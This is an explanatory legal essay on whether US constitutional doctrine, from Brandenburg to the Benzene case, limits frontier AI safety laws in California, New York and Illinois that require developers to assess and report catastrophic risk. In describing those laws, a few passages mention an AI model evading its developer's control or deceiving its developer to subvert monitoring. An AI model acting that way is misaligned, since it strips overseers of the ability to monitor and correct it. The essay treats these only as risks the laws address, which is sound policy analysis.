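# Constitutional limits on AI safety duties imposed without a finding of specific danger

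## What do AI safety laws require, and what finding of danger do they rest on?

Frontier AI safety laws require the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models to look for catastrophic risks in those models and report what they find. Three American states have passed such laws, and the European Union's AI Act contains comparable duties. California's governor signed the first of the state laws, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on September 29, 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill from the year before, according to an alert from the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois Governor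 JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require these developers to hire independent auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

These laws apply to a company based on how much computing power it has used and, for the heavier duties, its revenue. The government does not first have to show that the company or any of its models is dangerous. A developer must therefore study a danger that the state has not shown to exist, write down its conclusions and publish a good part of them. A large developer that fails to do so risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois.

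That arrangement invites several constitutional objections. Some American rules, called imminent-danger tests, let the government restrict speech or act only when serious harm is both likely and close at hand. The First Amendment limits compelled speech, which is speech the government requires from a person or company. A developer might also argue that the duties are too vague to follow or too burdensome for an unproven risk.

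A defender of the laws could reply that a state required to prove danger before asking questions could rarely ask them, because the company that built a model holds most of the evidence about what it can do. But this argument has no obvious limit, since a legislature could use it to make almost any company investigate itself on a suspicion. No court is known to have ruled on any of the three laws as of early December 2026, so the dispute relies largely on analogies to older cases about other products and disclosures.

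### The duties in the three statutes

The Illinois and New York legislatures copied much of California's law, SB 53, often word for word. The text of SB 53 used here is *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Later fine-tuning by the developer counts toward the total. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The other two states use the same figures. Both numbers are proxies for danger but don't measure it, so the laws can cover the developer of a harmless model and miss the developer of a harmful one.

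The developer must look for "catastrophic risk". The statutes define this as a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing property damage above $1 billion. The risk must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people could get in substantially similar form elsewhere, as well as falls in a company's share value. It sets a minimum severity but no minimum probability or time limit, so a risk that might materialize in five years can qualify if it is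 foreseeable and material.

The main duty is for large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they manage these risks. Each statute lists ten topics that the framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which the developer would regard a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) and the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. New York's wording is slightly more demanding. The amended text from the New York State Legislature requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California and Illinois require them to describe only how they "approach" it.

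The laws specify which topics a company must address but let the company decide how to address them. No provision sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop, and none orders it to withhold a dangerous model. The laws therefore mostly impose assess-and-report duties, which require a developer to examine a model's risks and tell the public or the government the result, but not to stop or change the model. The label is imperfect because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework violates the law. If it has promised to hold back a model above some threshold, it must keep that promise or change the framework and, within 30 days, publish the new version with a justification.

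Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, at or before its release. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts: a website, a contact channel, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that finds no such risk can say so in the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and material whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. All three statutes forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made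 in good faith.

Some information goes only to the government. Large developers must send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the state emergency management agency in Illinois. Both the summaries and the incident reports that all frontier developers must file are exempt from public-records laws.

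New York and Illinois also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the program's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, but nothing about risk. California has no equivalent condition.

Illinois requires the most verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an independent third party with no financial interest in it to audit its compliance each year. The auditor gets access to unredacted materials and must assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the company did what the section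 requires, which is different from checking whether its model is safe.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
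| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Yearly |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Legislative findings | Yes | Yes | None |

Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties in the last rows of the table, and only against large developers. A smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law in all three states, but the main penalty clause does not apply to it. The statutes are also severable, so a court could strike down one duty, such as publishing risk assessments, and leave the duty to report incidents in force.

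### Imminent risk as a deadline

These laws do refer to imminent danger. SB 53 uses the word "imminent" once, in its section on critical safety incidents. Such an incident can be a death or injury resulting from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

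A developer that discovers such a deception has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. In New York and Illinois, it has 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If it also discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must inform an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. Imminent danger therefore shortens the deadline and may change who must be told, but it does not create the general duty. The framework, the transparency report and the quarterly summaries were due before the discovery and would have been due even if no incident had happened. The developer also decides, in the first instance, whether the risk is imminent.

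SB 53 and SB 315 use the phrase "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety only in their whistleblower provisions, which protect an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose such a danger. That belief does not affect whether the company must assess and report. The amended RAISE Act has no counterpart to these provisions.

### Who has found what

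"Finding" can mean three things in this debate. A legislative finding is a legislature's statement of the general problem that a law addresses, and it names no particular developer or model. An agency finding, as used here, is an official body's determination that a particular product, firm or act is dangerous, based on evidence about that product or firm. A court finding is a court's decision on the same kind of question after both sides have had the chance to contest the evidence. Below, "specific finding of danger" means a determination by an agency or a court.

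California's legislature made sixteen findings in SB 53, and those on danger are cautious. The central one is that, without careful development, "there is concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", such as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Another refers to advances in capability that "could pose potential catastrophic risk". The legislature did not claim that any existing model is dangerous, but it supported its concern by citing testimony at its own hearings and a report on frontier AI policy that the governor had released.

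The legislature made more definite findings about information. It found that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. It also found that incident reports let the government respond if threatening capabilities emerge. On a close reading, SB 53 rests on a finding that the public knows too little about a possible danger. That is easier to support than a finding of danger, and it fits the law, which mostly requires reports. A critic could argue from the same passage that compulsion is less necessary because the leading companies already publish such frameworks.

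New York's findings repeat this reasoning nearly word for word, including the "concern" about what systems "could" do, but omit California's list of examples. Illinois's SB 315 contains no findings and goes straight from its short title to its definitions. The nearest substitute is a press statement by its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, about putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". This reason is openly precautionary, and it is one senator's explanation, which the General Assembly did not vote on.

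The duties in all three statutes apply without an agency first finding danger. State offices receive and review incident reports, and California's Department of Technology must review recent evidence every year and recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Those recommendations concern whole categories of models and developers. In New York and Illinois, the supervising office can impose a fine of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, but the hearing concerns a missing or false disclosure statement or an unpaid fee. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported in November 2026 that New York has also set up a research center at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review the companies' frameworks. Its evaluations might eventually resemble findings about particular models, but nothing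 in the amended RAISE Act ties a developer's duties to them.

A court becomes involved later still, when an attorney general sues for a penalty. The judge would then ask whether the company published, reported or complied as required. If the claim is that the company made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, the judge may also need to assess how large the risk was. By then, the duty to assess and report will already have bound the company for months or years.

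### The levels of review

Whether hedged findings like California's are enough depends on how strictly a court reviews them. American courts apply different levels of review to different kinds of law, and four of those levels are relevant here.

Rational-basis review, which courts use for ordinary economic regulation, is the most lenient standard. A law survives if any conceivable facts would make it a reasonable means to a legitimate end, and the challenger has to rule out all such facts.

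Zauderer review, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, applies to required disclosures in commercial speech. Commercial speech is speech tied to a commercial transaction, and it gets less constitutional protection than other speech. Under this test, the government may require a company to disclose factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a proper government interest and not unduly burdensome.

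Intermediate scrutiny puts a heavier burden on the state, which must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest without reaching much further than necessary. For commercial speech, this is the *Central Hudson* test, from a 1980 case about a ban on an electric utility's promotional advertising.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest standard to satisfy. The state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Courts generally apply it when a law regulates speech because of its content, unless an exception applies, such as the one for commercial speech.

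The level of scrutiny a court applies may well decide the case. A "concern" about what AI systems "could" do would very probably be enough to uphold SB 53 under rational-basis review, but on its own it would probably not be enough under strict scrutiny.

### The law in December 2026

Only SB 53 is in force. The codified text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) sets an effective date of January 1, 2027. New York has opened a registration portal, and large developers must register by that date, according to National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

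Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as the RAISE Act, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also explains. The statute sets no later start date for transparency and incident reports. In 2027, therefore, a large developer's Illinois report must summarize assessments it made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require it to have, though most such companies will presumably already have one for California. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws together as a de facto national standard, since developers of these models operate nationwide.

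A valid federal law could override these state laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. So far no federal statute does. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI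 Laws* (2026) observed. The order to challenge state laws does not displace any of them unless a court agrees with the challenge.

The proposal closest to these state laws is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill from July 2026 that covers developers above the same 10²⁶ threshold. As introduced, it would stop states from placing further substantive duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Duties of these kinds make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, has since been reworking it to preempt only less stringent state laws, and that her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*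 (Keith, 2026) reports that on December 1 two panelists, a Utah legislator and the head of a privacy group, doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

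## What do the imminent-danger tests govern?

The best-known imminent-danger test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 case about a speech at a Ku Klux Klan rally, and it limits laws that punish people for advocating crime. A separate rule, even harder for the government to satisfy, limits orders that stop someone from publishing. An assess-and-report duty instead makes a company speak and, apart from a ban on materially false statements, leaves it free to say whatever else it likes. Neither side in the dispute over frontier AI laws can therefore probably win by arguing about how close the danger is. One old case does support the developers, though, and the state's best precedent is weaker than it once was.

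### Clear and present danger

According to Justia's *Subsequent Punishment*, a chapter of an annotated Constitution, the Supreme Court at first seemed inclined to hold that a legislature could punish people for urging any act it could make criminal. The Court took a new approach in *Schenck v. United States* (1919), a case about leaflets that denounced the military draft. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the question was whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of an evil Congress had a right to prevent.

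This was not yet much protection. Schenck lost unanimously, although the most inflammatory sentence in his leaflet only told readers to do their share to uphold the people's rights, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). Later in 1919, the majority in *Abrams v. United States* upheld convictions for two circulars attacking the war. Holmes demanded more in his dissent, writing that only "the present danger of immediate evil or an intent to bring it about" allowed Congress to limit the expression of opinion. He would have accepted either danger or intent, whereas the modern test requires both.

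The next dispute was about who decides that speech is dangerous, and it resembles the one over AI laws. New York had made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force. In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), the majority reasoned that the legislature had already judged such speech harmful, so the Court had to ask only whether that judgment was reasonable, not whether Gitlow's manifesto endangered anyone. Holmes and Justice Louis Brandeis dissented.

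Two years later, in *Whitney v. California*, Brandeis wrote that a defendant could still argue that her speech posed no danger, even if the legislature had declared that kind of speech criminal. He voted to uphold Whitney's conviction only because she had not made that argument at trial. On his view, a legislative finding could not replace a specific finding of danger when the state wanted to punish someone for speaking.

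As the U.S. Supreme Court summarized his reasoning in *American Communications Association v. Douds* (1950), Brandeis required the danger to be imminent because he thought people should fight harmful ideas with words. On this view, the state may punish an utterance only when force is very likely to follow before anyone has time to reply.

### The *Dennis* formula

In *Dennis*, a jury convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to organize the party to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government, though nobody had shown that a revolution was near. Learned Hand, the appeals court judge who upheld the convictions, asked how long a government that has discovered such a conspiracy must wait before acting, according to *Dennis v. United States*, an entry in MTSU's First Amendment encyclopedia. He answered that courts must ask whether "the gravity of the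 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies whatever invasion of free speech is necessary to avoid the danger.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted this formula in an opinion that three other justices joined. Two more voted to uphold the convictions for their own reasons. Vinson wrote that the government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". He added that even an attempt doomed from the outset would be evil enough for Congress to prevent, which is hard to reconcile with a formula that discounts for improbability.

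An example with invented numbers shows how the formula works. Suppose that a new AI model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a single loss of $1 billion, the statutory threshold for property damage. The discounted evil is:

1/1,000 × $1,000,000,000 = $1,000,000

Under the formula, this risk counts the same as a certain loss of $1 million. If an assessment and report cost the developer $200,000 and removed the risk entirely, the formula would support requiring them. But a report seldom does that. If it lowered the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, it would avert an expected loss of only $100,000, half its cost. A state that relied on the formula would need to estimate how much the duty would reduce the risk, as well as how bad the catastrophe would be.

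The result also depends heavily on the probability of the loss, which is hard to estimate for something that has never happened. The same loss counts as $10 million at a 1-in-100 chance and $10,000 at 1 in 100,000. A large enough loss will outweigh almost any burden, even if its probability is tiny. The calculation is only an illustration, since Hand was weighing danger against lost freedom of speech, which has no price in dollars. Vinson conceded that the standard was "not a neat, mathematical formulary".

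### *Brandenburg* and its three elements

Clarence Brandenburg, a Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television reporter to a rally at a farm, where the reporter's cameraman filmed him saying there might have to be some "revengeance" if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court continued to "suppress" white people. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 law much like the one in *Whitney*.

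In U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the justices reversed the conviction and overruled *Whitney*. A state, they held, may not punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking unless three things are true:

- **Intent:** the speaker directs the advocacy at producing lawless action.
- **Imminence:** the lawless action is about to happen.
- **Likelihood:** the advocacy is likely to bring that action about.

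The Court applied these elements strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). Officers were clearing antiwar demonstrators from a street at Indiana University when Gregory Hess said, with an obscenity, that the demonstrators would take the street later. The Court overturned his conviction for disorderly conduct. It reasoned that, at worst, he had urged people to break the law at some indefinite future time. He also had not addressed his words to any particular person or group, so the state had no good evidence that he intended to start disorder or was likely to do so.

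The hypothetical AI risk would easily fail this test. A loss with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening is not likely, and one that might come in an unspecified year is not imminent. Developers also do not ordinarily intend a catastrophe when they release a model.

*Brandenburg* would be the wrong test even if the danger were certain and imminent, because the developer would not be advocating anything. If engineers switched on a model knowing it would escape their control overnight, the state could not convict them of incitement, though it might well be able to stop them under the separate rules on emergency action against dangerous products.

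The *Brandenburg* Court did not overrule *Dennis*. It explained in a footnote that *Dennis* had upheld the Communist leaders' convictions on the theory that the statute already contained the imminence requirement. That explanation is hard to reconcile with what Vinson wrote about the putsch. In separate opinions, Justice Hugo Black understood the Court to be citing *Dennis* without endorsing its danger test, and Justice William O. Douglas complained that *Dennis* had distorted the test "beyond recognition". The *Dennis* formula is still a useful way to think about risk, but a prosecutor who relied on it today to punish advocacy would probably lose.

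### The rule against prior restraints

A prior restraint is a law or order that forbids a communication before it happens, whereas a criminal penalty comes afterward. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. The Court allowed for a few exceptions, such as an order barring a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

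In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The Court refused to block publication. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Only one other justice joined his opinion, but lawyers now often treat the phrase as the standard that a prior restraint must satisfy.

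Eight years later, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, decided that the government had satisfied it. He temporarily barred a magazine from printing the technical parts of an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. He had read affidavits from experts on both sides, and he relied on a federal statute that forbids people to disclose nuclear weapons data if they have reason to believe that doing so will harm the United States.

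Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would still need a large industrial base and skilled scientists to build the bomb. He nevertheless found that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, because it could help a medium-sized country develop the weapon faster. Publication would immediately and permanently reveal the secret, even though the explosion he feared might be years away, if it ever came.

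Warren justified the order by comparing the two mistakes he might make. A wrongful injunction would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later. A wrongful refusal "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this a "disparity of risk". His reasoning is close to the *Dennis* formula, but he gave much more attention to the gravity of the harm than to its probability.

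Warren (1979) refused to lift the injunction in a second *Progressive* ruling that June, even though the government had mistakenly left two documents revealing key parts of the design on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Newspapers then published letters disclosing the secret or pointing to sources for it. The government gave up, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and the article ran that November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The case is weak authority for restraining anyone else because the Supreme Court never considered it.

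### Does the gravity of AI risk justify the duties?

A defender of the AI laws could argue from these cases that if a court could block an article because it might help another country build a hydrogen bomb, a state can surely require a company to write a report about a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The defender could add that the potential harm is enormous and that, under *Dennis*, the government need not wait for the plot to be complete.

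Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider a much more restrictive policy, a classification system that would bar scientists from publishing certain AI findings without the government's permission. They conclude that defending such a system may require convincing a court that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Both work for organizations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and they support some restrictions on it.

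They doubt that existing cases would be enough, because they see no clear precedent for letting a speculative risk justify a prior restraint, even if the risk is to human survival. The government could prove the hydrogen bomb's power, but they judged that AI, as of September 2025, had not yet demonstrated comparable destruction. New evidence could weaken that contrast, but a court would still have to decide whether the evidence showed that the particular publication at issue was dangerous.

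The bigger problem with using the argument from gravity to defend reporting duties is that the state would be asking the court to apply a test that the state would probably fail. None of the three legislatures came close to finding that a particular model is about to cause a catastrophe. A state that claimed to satisfy *Brandenburg* or the prior-restraint rule would invite the court to demand the proof that these statutes were written not to require.

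If the size of a possible AI catastrophe could satisfy the tests by itself, the state could also use that reasoning to censor research or punish people who argue for building more powerful models. Judges would have good reason to resist that argument, and a state that wants only a report doesn't need to make it.

The gravity of the threatened harm may help the state more under a different test. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups certain kinds of training without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. How much evidence the state would need under such tests is a separate question.

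### Does the absence of imminent danger defeat them?

A developer could argue the reverse, that SB 53's ordinary duties are unconstitutional because the government may restrict speech only in the face of imminent danger. SB 53 treats imminent danger only as a reason for faster reporting, so its ordinary duties apply even when there is none. Mark and Scher's doubts about speculative risks might seem to support this argument, but they were writing about restrictions on publishing research, not about reports.

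The reason for the imminent-danger tests suggests that they do not apply to a duty to assess and report, though this argument, like the one from gravity, assumes that they do. Brandeis wanted the state not to suppress a harmful idea while people still had time to answer it. A law that requires a safety report silences nobody, and it may give the public more information to debate. A developer can still say in its report that it considers talk of AI catastrophe absurd.

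The developer could reply that compulsion also distorts public debate, because it makes a company talk about a subject the state has chosen. This is a serious objection and the basis of the law on compelled speech. But waiting for an emergency would not remove the distortion, because a company required to publish a warning the day before a disaster would be compelled to speak just as much as one required to publish it a year earlier.

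The closest Supreme Court decision on the issue is *Douds*. A 1947 federal law denied a union access to the federal labor board unless its officers filed a yearly affidavit swearing that they were not Communists and did not believe in overthrowing the government by force. The unions argued that the clear-and-present-danger test had to apply. The Court disagreed, writing that it was a mistake to use the phrase "as a mechanical test in every case touching First Amendment freedoms".

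The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that Congress was trying to prevent political strikes, which union leaders could call without persuading the public of anything, rather than to suppress Communist ideas. It wrote that requiring proof of imminent danger to the nation would be "an absurdity" where a law has a relatively small effect on speech and protects a substantial public interest. Instead, the Court weighed the law's effect on speech against the harm from strikes, and upheld the law. A year later, in *Dennis*, it repeated that the danger test had not been appropriate for the affidavit, because Congress had aimed at conduct.

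A state could say much the same about frontier AI laws. They mainly address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a safety report is less intrusive than an oath about one's political beliefs. But the comparison has weaknesses. Congress had evidence of past political strikes, including one in 1941 at a Milwaukee plant making defense materials. The affidavit was also meant to keep certain people out of powerful jobs, while the AI laws mostly require reports and don't restrict the underlying conduct, so a developer could fairly argue that the state is regulating almost nothing but its speech.

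*Douds* is also a product of the early Cold War. Congress replaced the affidavit in 1959 with a criminal ban on Communists holding union office, and in *United States v. Brown* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down the ban as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people or groups without a trial. A modern court might hesitate to follow *Douds* in tolerating political oaths, but its narrower point, that the danger test does not govern every law affecting speech, is much easier to accept.

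Developers can find support in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), which held that public schools could not force children to salute the flag. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the state could suppress opinions only when they posed a clear and present danger, and that compelling someone to affirm a belief would seem to require "even more immediate and urgent grounds than silence". Taken literally, that sentence would extend the danger test to compelled speech and make it stricter.

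The danger test in *West Virginia v. Barnette* probably does not apply to a safety report. The schoolchildren in that case had to profess loyalty to a set of ideas, whereas a developer has to describe its own product and procedures. Some of what the developer must write, such as its judgment of how serious a risk is, may be closer to opinion than to fact, and that could affect the level of review. But courts now decide compelled-speech cases mainly by choosing among levels of review, such as strict scrutiny and *Zauderer* review, and not by asking whether danger is imminent. A reporting law can therefore be invalid even if *Brandenburg* does not apply to it. Lawfare, a legal publication that has discussed SB 53 and the RAISE Act, warns legislators that laws requiring companies to publish information about their AI systems can face First Amendment scrutiny.

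The filing condition in New York and Illinois is the part of these statutes most open to a prior-restraint challenge, because a large developer must meet it before deploying a frontier model. Mark and Scher explain that a licensing system for speech must have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and that the government must justify any refusal. A developer could invoke those safeguards only if a court accepted that developing or releasing a model is protected speech, which scholars dispute. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that even model outputs fall into less protected categories. Even if those safeguards applied, the condition does not let an official keep a model off the market because of the contents of the developer's risk assessment.

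## Can the state regulate conduct before danger is shown?

A state can regulate conduct before danger is shown, as long as it is not regulating speech. American legislatures often require businesses to take precautions without first proving that any of them is about to hurt someone, and the Constitution requires little more than a plausible reason. When courts have struck down a safety rule because an agency had not first found a danger, they have usually been enforcing the statute that gave the agency its power. The frontier AI laws do not require a finding of danger before the duties to assess and report apply. A developer therefore has a weak argument unless it can persuade a court that the duties burden its speech.

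### Three cases on ordinary regulation

The oldest of the leading cases is *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Massachusetts let local boards of health order vaccination when they thought it necessary, and the Cambridge board did so in February 1902, when smallpox was spreading there. Henning Jacobson refused, and a court fined him $5 after the trial judge excluded the evidence he offered to prove that vaccination was harmful. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fine. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a legislature may choose between competing medical theories, and that courts should step in only if a health law has "no real or substantial relation" to its purpose or plainly invades a constitutional right.

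Defenders of the AI laws should be careful with Jacobson v. Massachusetts. Justice Harlan deferred to the legislature about how to fight smallpox, but nobody disputed that smallpox was in Cambridge, and a local board had decided that vaccination was necessary. He also wrote of the public guarding itself against "imminent danger".

His remarks on quarantine are more useful to the state. He thought that if passengers on a ship had caught yellow fever or cholera, officials could sometimes hold a traveler who seemed healthy until an inspection showed that the danger of spread had passed. The state would be restricting someone to find out whether there was a danger, but it would still have a reason to suspect that particular ship.

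In *Williamson v. Lee Optical Co.* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that responded to no emergency. Oklahoma had barred opticians from putting a customer's old lenses into new frames without a prescription from an optometrist or ophthalmologist. The trial court thought the rule pointless because an optician could measure a lens with ordinary tools. Justice William O. Douglas conceded that the rule might be needless and wasteful in many cases, but wrote that the legislature "might have concluded" that people needed prescriptions often enough to justify it, or that eye examinations would catch hidden diseases.

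Douglas wrote that it was enough that there was "an evil at hand for correction" and that the law could be thought a rational way to correct it. The evil in Oklahoma was that some people might get badly fitted glasses or miss a diagnosis, and Douglas cited no figures on how often either happened. That weakens the argument a developer might make that no AI catastrophe is "at hand."

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Beach Communications, Inc., et al* (1993). Congress had required cable television operators to get a local franchise. It exempted systems that served only commonly owned buildings and did not use public rights-of-way. Companies that ran rooftop satellite systems for separately owned buildings objected to the distinction. An appeals court could not think of a good reason for it and asked the Federal Communications Commission to supply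 one. The commission replied that it knew of none beyond those one of the judges had already suggested.

The government still won. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a legislature's choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", and that under rational-basis review it does not matter whether the legislature had a given justification in mind. He found two possible justifications sufficient. Systems in commonly owned buildings might be too small to be worth regulating, which was the commission's own reason for an earlier exemption, and the first operator to wire a block of separately owned buildings might gain a monopoly.

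Under this rule, a state would almost certainly defeat a challenge to its AI law. A legislator could reasonably suppose that the models trained with the most computing power are the most likely to have dangerous new abilities, and that a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to look for them. Illinois, which made no legislative findings, would have as strong a case as California, which made sixteen. Thomas also called the placement of such lines "virtually unreviewable", so a developer just above the threshold could not win by pointing to a riskier model just below it. How well computing power predicts risk matters more to whether the duties are proportionate.

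Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result in *Beach* but not with the test. He wrote in a concurrence that review based on any conceivable set of facts is "tantamount to no review at all". He wanted more than a plausible explanation when Congress burdens one group and spares a similar one. His criticism is fair, since almost anyone can invent a reason for almost any law, but no other justice joined him.

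Thomas's rule does not cover laws that infringe fundamental rights. The satellite companies had also argued that the franchise requirement violated the First Amendment, and the Court left that argument undecided. In *Lee Optical*, the Court also upheld a ban on advertising eyeglasses as an ordinary business regulation, but a court today would review the ban as a restriction on commercial speech. These precedents therefore help a state most with duties such as carrying out a risk assessment or following a safety framework, and least with the duty to publish.

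### The Benzene case

Agencies have less freedom than legislatures because they can do only what a statute allows. The best-known example is *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), which lawyers call the Benzene case. Benzene, a chemical found in gasoline and many solvents, causes leukemia at high concentrations. In 1978 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

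OSHA had little evidence about how benzene affected workers at or below 10 parts per million. The U.S. Supreme Court found only one study that pointed to a higher leukemia risk at those levels. Dow Chemical had counted three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2, but Dow's researchers did not consider this proof, partly because the three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals. Under its general policy, OSHA instead presumed that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as employers could feasibly go. OSHA estimated that the new standard would cost $266 million in equipment and at least $187 million in first-year operating costs. The standard would reduce benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers.

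The Court threw out the standard. Stevens, writing for a plurality of four justices, noted that the statute defined a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He reasoned that a rule can't be necessary to make a workplace safe unless the workplace is unsafe. He added that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air. OSHA therefore had to find that benzene posed a significant risk at the existing limit and that a change would reduce it. Stevens also wrote, in a part of the opinion that only three justices supported, that OSHA had to show such a risk was more likely than not.

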